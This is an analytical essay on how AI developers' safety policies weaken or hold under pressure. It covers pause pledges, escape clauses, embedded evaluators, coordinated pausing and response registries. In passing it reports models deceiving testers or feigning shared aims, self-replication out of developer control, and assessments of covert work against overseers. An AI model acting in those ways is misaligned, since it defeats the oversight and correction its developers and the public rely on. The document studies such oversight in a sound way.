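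Karnofsky's account of the pressure is believable because it doesn't flatter Anthropic, where he works. But the pressure arose both because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences for Anthropic and because Anthropic made that finding itself. Anthropic removed many of the consequences and continued to judge its own models. It could instead have kept the consequences and let someone else decide when they applied.

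Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026 is a rough test of his prediction that honesty would become easier once it had milder consequences. The company admitted meeting its automated-research threshold, whose closest equivalent under the old policy would have called for a pause or slowdown. The admission fits his prediction, though a company selling shares has legal reasons to be candid. In return for this candour, Anthropic gave up the requirement to slow down after such a finding.

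### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

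OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's second version also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. A release is easier to observe than an approaching one, though it is hard to compare safeguards from outside. The duty to announce the change is a strength, because the public would learn that OpenAI had lowered its protections and which rival it blamed.

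OpenAI's minimum standard for its safeguards is weak because it depends on how strong a rival's are. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 30 percent. OpenAI could cut its own protection to 35 percent and still be the more careful company. It could also more easily argue that the cut added little risk, because determined criminals could already use the rival's model. If several developers had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for them all. GovAI raised a related concern about Anthropic's old escape clause, warning that a company would be tempted to call the extra risk small even when it wasn't.

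Anthropic no longer needs a clause like this for its most demanding safeguards, because it has stopped promising them unconditionally. OpenAI's written rule is still stricter, but OpenAI can loosen it in response to its rivals' conduct, just when competition makes the rule hardest to follow.

### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

According to an unsourced photo caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted".

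Its two halves match two different documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. It does not count how many companies moved their thresholds, and it predates Anthropic's version 3.0. The goalpost wording probably comes from the Future of Life Institute's index, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the complaint as "moving the goalposts". The most likely explanation is that somebody merged the two, though nobody has confirmed it.

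The two sources don't support the merged claim because they don't cover the same companies. METR's nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Of these, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated. It did not grade Magic, G42, Microsoft or Amazon. It gave xAI a failing grade but did not list it among the companies that had weakened a pledge.

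The four companies had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which is different from moving a threshold. A company can keep its definition of a dangerous model but stop promising to halt when it builds one. In version 3.0, Anthropic both weakened its pledge and replaced its two thresholds for automated research with one. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that four leading developers weakened their promises to pause. That is still serious, because the four include the three companies with the highest safety grades.

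### Warning signs that have already passed

Some critics think the standard for when AI companies should stop had shifted long before 2026. They argue that if a sensible person had been asked in 2020 when companies should stop, one obvious answer would have been when a model deceived people or pretended to share its developer's aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made that commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed.

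The thought experiment is useful because nobody in 2020 had a model worth billions waiting for release, so the rule can be judged separately from the product it would delay. It also counters the excuse that each warning sign was a borderline case, since a cautious rule would apply when a system looks potentially dangerous, even without proof.

But anyone writing the 2020 list today knows what has happened since and can choose conditions that models have already met. A list actually written in 2020 might have included many signs that never appeared, or some that turned out to be harmless. When a model deceives its testers in an artificial exercise, that may be a serious warning, or the model may be imitating a story it has read. The proposal's only condition for ending the pause is agreement among researchers who rarely agree.

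Rules that companies did write down are better evidence. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered was dangerous enough to need them. It may have been right, but it did loosen a published trigger.

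It is also not quite true that nobody responded to the warning signs, since OpenAI improvised a pause after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Telling a revision from an evasion

Any plan for a new technology will contain mistakes, and a company that could never correct them would be stuck with bad rules. Karnofsky argued that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not hard to change every policy for any reason. Outsiders can use four questions to judge which kind of change they are looking at:

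1. Did the company change the rule before it had a particular model that the rule would hold back?
2. Can it point to something it has learned since writing the rule, other than that the rule is expensive?
3. Did it replace what it removed with something that restrains it about as much?
4. Did it say plainly what it was giving up?

The table applies these questions to three changes in AI policies or their interpretation and, for comparison, to how the American exchanges repaired their trading halts.

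| Change | Before a case was waiting? | Something learned? | Comparable restraint? | Stated plainly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges replace their trading-halt triggers, 1998 | Yes, between crashes | Yes; rising share prices had made the old triggers too sensitive | Yes, triggers set as percentages | Yes |
| Anthropic makes self-replication a checkpoint, 2024 | Unclear | A new judgement of the danger | Partly, through extra testing | Yes |
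| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Yes, though it thought it might reach the thresholds within two years | Partly | No; reports and public goals | Yes |
| OpenAI adds a condition about autonomy when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | No | No; it called the wording ambiguous | No | Only partly, on page 29 of a report |

OpenAI's reading of its own rule looks most like an evasion, because the company could have removed the ambiguity beforehand but resolved it in its own favour while releasing the model. Gallagher similarly separates companies that evade a rule from those that ignore or change it.

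Version 3.0 is harder to classify. Anthropic had learned that its tests were less conclusive than it expected, which is a good reason to change the triggers, but it had learned much less about its rivals. Karnofsky himself wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and the 2023 policy had already provided for reckless competitors. Anthropic was open about the change, but the revision removed a restraint. The new reports and goals mostly produce information and effort, and would seldom require the company to hold back a dangerous model.

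The question about timing is the easiest to game. A developer that sees an expensive step coming can rewrite it two years in advance, as in the invented example, and claim that it had no particular model in mind. The question about replacement is harder to game, because outsiders can compare what the old and new texts would forbid.

Outsiders have less information than Anthropic, and under version 3.0 the company may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect, which leaves them no time to object beforehand. They therefore have reason to presume that a looser rule is a worse one, although Karnofsky wanted readers to judge each change on its merits without that presumption. Presuming against looser rules makes the company responsible for explaining the change, and the company knows its models best and has the most to gain.

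## What makes a pre-agreed step more likely to be taken?

Six devices might make a developer more likely to take a step that has become expensive. An automatic trigger takes the decision away from managers. An escape clause that carries a penalty increases what a company loses by breaking a promise, and outside verification makes a broken promise harder to hide. Joint commitments and rehearsal make a promise easier to keep, because a company loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too, or if its staff know how to restart. Disclosing planned responses in advance may make promises somewhat harder to break and easier to keep. A company acting alone can adopt part of each device, but usually the weaker part.

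| Device | What a company can do alone | What needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | Build them into its own systems | A government has to forbid the company from switching them off |
| Escape clause with a price | Deposit money with an independent trustee | A government has to impose any fine |
| Outside verification | Admit evaluators and let them publish | A government has to give evaluators a right of access, or a power to stop work |
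| Joint commitments | Publish the terms on which it would pause | Rivals have to accept, and competition authorities have to allow it |
| Rehearsal | Practise stopping its own models | Cloud companies, customers and agencies have to join larger exercises |
| Advance disclosure | Publish its plans | A public authority has to run a common registry |

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger saves the time people need to notice an alarm, meet and decide. Suppose harm grows by $h$ for each hour of delay, people need $T$ hours to decide, a share $p$ of alarms are real, and a needless stop costs $F$. If people would always decide correctly in the end, it is still better to stop automatically when

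$$phT>(1-p)F.$$

Suppose one alarm in 20 is real and people need two hours to respond. If restarting a training job costs $50,000, an automatic stop is worthwhile once the harm would grow by more than $475,000 an hour. If the stop halts a whole development programme at a cost of $20 million, the harm would have to grow by more than $190 million an hour. Automatic triggers therefore suit narrow technical stops much better than the top of a ladder. The formula understates their value, however, because it leaves out the chance that managers decide wrongly, which is a major reason for having an automatic trigger.

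The best evidence for automatic steps comes from the American stock exchanges, which halted trading on time on four days in March 2020. OpenAI has a close equivalent, which automatically stops a model if it reaches the internet during training. Neither example shows whether a company would leave an automatic halt in place for months.

The main weakness of an automatic system is that it follows its measure even when the measure is bad, as Silicon Valley Bank's healthy capital figures showed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms create pressure to relax a trigger, and that without constant upkeep the measurements decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

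A good compromise is to make stopping the default and let people cancel it. OpenAI, for example, gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm about Astra. They can still correct a mistaken measurement, but if they don't decide in time, a pause follows.

### Escape clauses with a price

A promise may work better if it can be broken in a crisis. The economist Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. Without a penalty, nobody would believe the promise of low inflation. But if the government could never overrule the banker, the banker would keep to the policy even in a severe shock, when almost everyone would prefer a different one. In the model, the best penalty is large enough that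 the government leaves the banker alone in ordinary times, but small enough that it would step in during a crisis.

In Lohmann's model, the government can set any penalty for breaking its commitment, even a prohibitive one. Real promises are harder to make unbreakable, which strengthens her case. If people expect a government or company to abandon a strict rule altogether in the first extreme case, they have little reason to believe the rule. They can more easily believe one that allows an exception in that case, with a known penalty.

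Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer promises to pause whenever a model meets a certain trigger. In nine cases out of ten, pausing costs $0.3 billion. In the tenth, a rival is about to take the lead and pausing costs $5 billion. Continuing would cause an expected $1 billion of harm in every case, all of it to other people.

| Rule | What the developer does | Average cost to everyone, per case |
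|---|---|---|
| No promise | Never pauses | $1 billion |
| A promise it cannot break | Always pauses | $0.77 billion |
| A promise it can break for $1 billion | Pauses nine times and pays once | $0.37 billion |

The payment isn't a net cost to society, because somebody receives it. But the amount matters a great deal, because at $100 million the developer would pay every time instead of pausing.

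So far AI developers have set very small penalties for backing out of a pre-agreed step. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals requires the company to make a public announcement and meet a few conditions, but not to pay anything. Karnofsky feared that nobody would react if Anthropic used its old clause, in which case the company would have faced almost no penalty. Mengesha proposes bonds or insurance that companies would forfeit if they didn't act when their declared triggers were met. For this to work, somebody outside the company would have to judge whether a trigger had been met. The bond would also have to stay in force through any revision of the policy, or the company could rewrite its promise and take the money back.

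A company that never uses its escape clause may still be bending the rule. In Lohmann's model, the central banker knows when the government would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. Similarly, a head of safety who expects the board to refuse a three-month pause may ask for two weeks.

A clause that lets a company pay a fee instead of stopping is least suited to the most severe risks. The fee is meant to let the company continue when stopping would cost more than the harm from continuing, so someone has to estimate that harm. A fee is the wrong tool if the harm could include a catastrophe that no payment would repair. No AI developer has tried such a clause, so the support for it is theoretical.

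### Outside verification

A penalty for breaking a promise deters little if nobody finds out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

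#### Anthropic

Anthropic has come fairly close to its promise with one evaluator. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

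Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so METR appears to have won concessions in the negotiations.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.

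Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff have a reason to keep a valuable partner happy, even though Accenture could survive losing Anthropic.

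#### OpenAI

OpenAI tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

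On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to freely |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; the two sides have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
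| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' inner workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The publication rules are better than this list suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

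Even so, the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors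 can ask to speak to other staff.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment. The published terms support his account, though as a fired employee he may have a grievance.

For a restriction ladder, the assessments' narrow scope matters more than the missing Slack messages. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may show a lot about whether a model is deceptive, but not necessarily whether managers had halted work when the framework required it.

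Evaluators also work slowly. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, too late to affect any decision made in August. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Evaluators with permanent desks should be quicker.

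The best evidence for outside verification is that evaluators have repeatedly found security flaws that companies had missed. There is no public case yet of a company taking a costly step because an evaluator was watching. Evaluators can publish their findings but can't order a company to stop, and companies choose their own evaluators. A bank can't choose its supervisor, who can legally order it to change course.

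### Joint commitments

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, was an early proposal for joint pauses. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

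Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of the scheme: voluntary pauses encouraged by public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests all the developers' models, and a law. They found the idea promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

Rivals who agree to stop improving their products look like a cartel. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even, in some cases, when the companies say the agreement protects public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A shared testing standard would probably be easier to defend than a halt to research. Using a single auditor also helps, because rivals would not have to show one another their plans, but they would still be agreeing to stop when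 the auditor told them to. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law could exempt particular safety agreements, which would protect companies better than an official's assurance that the government didn't intend to sue.

A pledge that binds only if every rival joins gives each of them a veto. Suppose there are five developers and each has an 80 percent chance of joining. If they decide independently, all five join with probability

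$$0.8^5\approx0.33.$$

If four are enough to bring the pledge into force, the probability rises to

$$0.8^5+5\times0.8^4\times0.2\approx0.74.$$

Lowering the requirement helps with an ordinary holdout, but not if the holdout is the company most likely to take the lead. The companies' decisions also wouldn't be independent, because one refusal makes the pledge less attractive to the others. Even the lower requirement is therefore less likely to be met than calculated.

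Companies may be more willing to make a joint pledge about releasing models than one about training them. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A pledge about release would still leave companies free to use dangerous models internally.

Vague triggers make cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers disagree about where the danger point lies, so any joint pledge could fail for the same reason. Embedded evaluators could remove one source of doubt by confirming that each company had stopped. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as expecting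 voluntary standard-setting to go better with evaluators in place.

No agreement of this kind between leading developers is public. A company could start by publishing its own terms. thezvi, repeating a request from the blogger Scott Alexander, asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Other companies would learn from his answer whether they had anything to negotiate about, though it would not bind anyone.

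### Rehearsal

A company that has practised stopping a model knows who gives the order, which customers need warning and how to restart it. If an off switch doesn't work, the company may also find out during practice, when nobody is in danger. The American exchanges' regular tests probably helped them halt trading on time in 2020. But nobody at the exchanges had to decide whether to halt, so their record is weak evidence on whether practice makes people more willing to give an expensive order.

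In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints the report, says they considered a cyberattack the most likely cause, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They were testing worst-case scenarios, but the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

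The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) also describes drills about public, legal and political backlash, but it relies on the same Axios report, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

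Neither account mentions anyone practising how to withdraw a model or stop training. The companies may do this privately, and OpenAI's claim that its Control Room can stop research output within 35 seconds suggests that someone has timed it. But on the public evidence, the exercises prepare companies better for managing the reaction to a disaster than for stopping one.

Nobody has shown that AI developers who rehearse a stop are more likely to order one later. Research on emergency exercises in other fields mostly measures what participants learn and how confident they feel, and seldom whether they follow the plan when doing so requires sacrifices.

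In a more useful exercise, the company would withdraw a real model from a small group of customers who had agreed beforehand, without warning the product team. The executive responsible for revenue would have to give the order, and an embedded evaluator would publish how long each stage took. This would show whether the company was able to withdraw a model, but not whether the executive would give up months of revenue, because everybody would know the model was coming back that afternoon.

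### Disclosing responses in advance

Frontier safety frameworks mostly explain how a company will prevent harm. Mengesha proposes that companies also disclose what they would do if prevention failed. A public authority would run a "Scenario Response Registry", and an independent panel would choose its library of possible emergencies. One emergency might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

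AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for these scenarios, listing what would trigger action, what they would do, and the money and staff they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For example, a cloud company might plan to wipe the servers running a runaway model, while the developer's plan depended on reading the logs on those servers. They could resolve this quickly if they found out beforehand. Drills and real incidents would then lead to new scenarios.

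Disclosure also makes a plan harder to abandon quietly. The filings would be standardised and dated, so anyone with access could see when a company weakened its plan. Mengesha's own paper illustrates the need for this. It describes developers' policies as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, which was no longer true of Anthropic's policy after February 2026.

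He argues that transparency may substantially improve coordination, even without a legal commitment. The best support for this in AI is indirect. Karnofsky credited Anthropic's publicly declared goal with improving its defences against jailbreaks, but the company could meet that goal without giving up a product. A published plan to withdraw a bestselling model would be a much harder test.

Companies also have reasons to file vague plans. Mengesha notes that vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while fixed triggers limit managers' freedom. Some details would have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew exactly what would cause a shutdown could provoke one. He suggests restricting access to the plans and rewarding good ones with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A government would have to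 provide these rewards and base them on what companies do in drills and real incidents. Otherwise a company could earn them with a well-written plan it didn't intend to follow.
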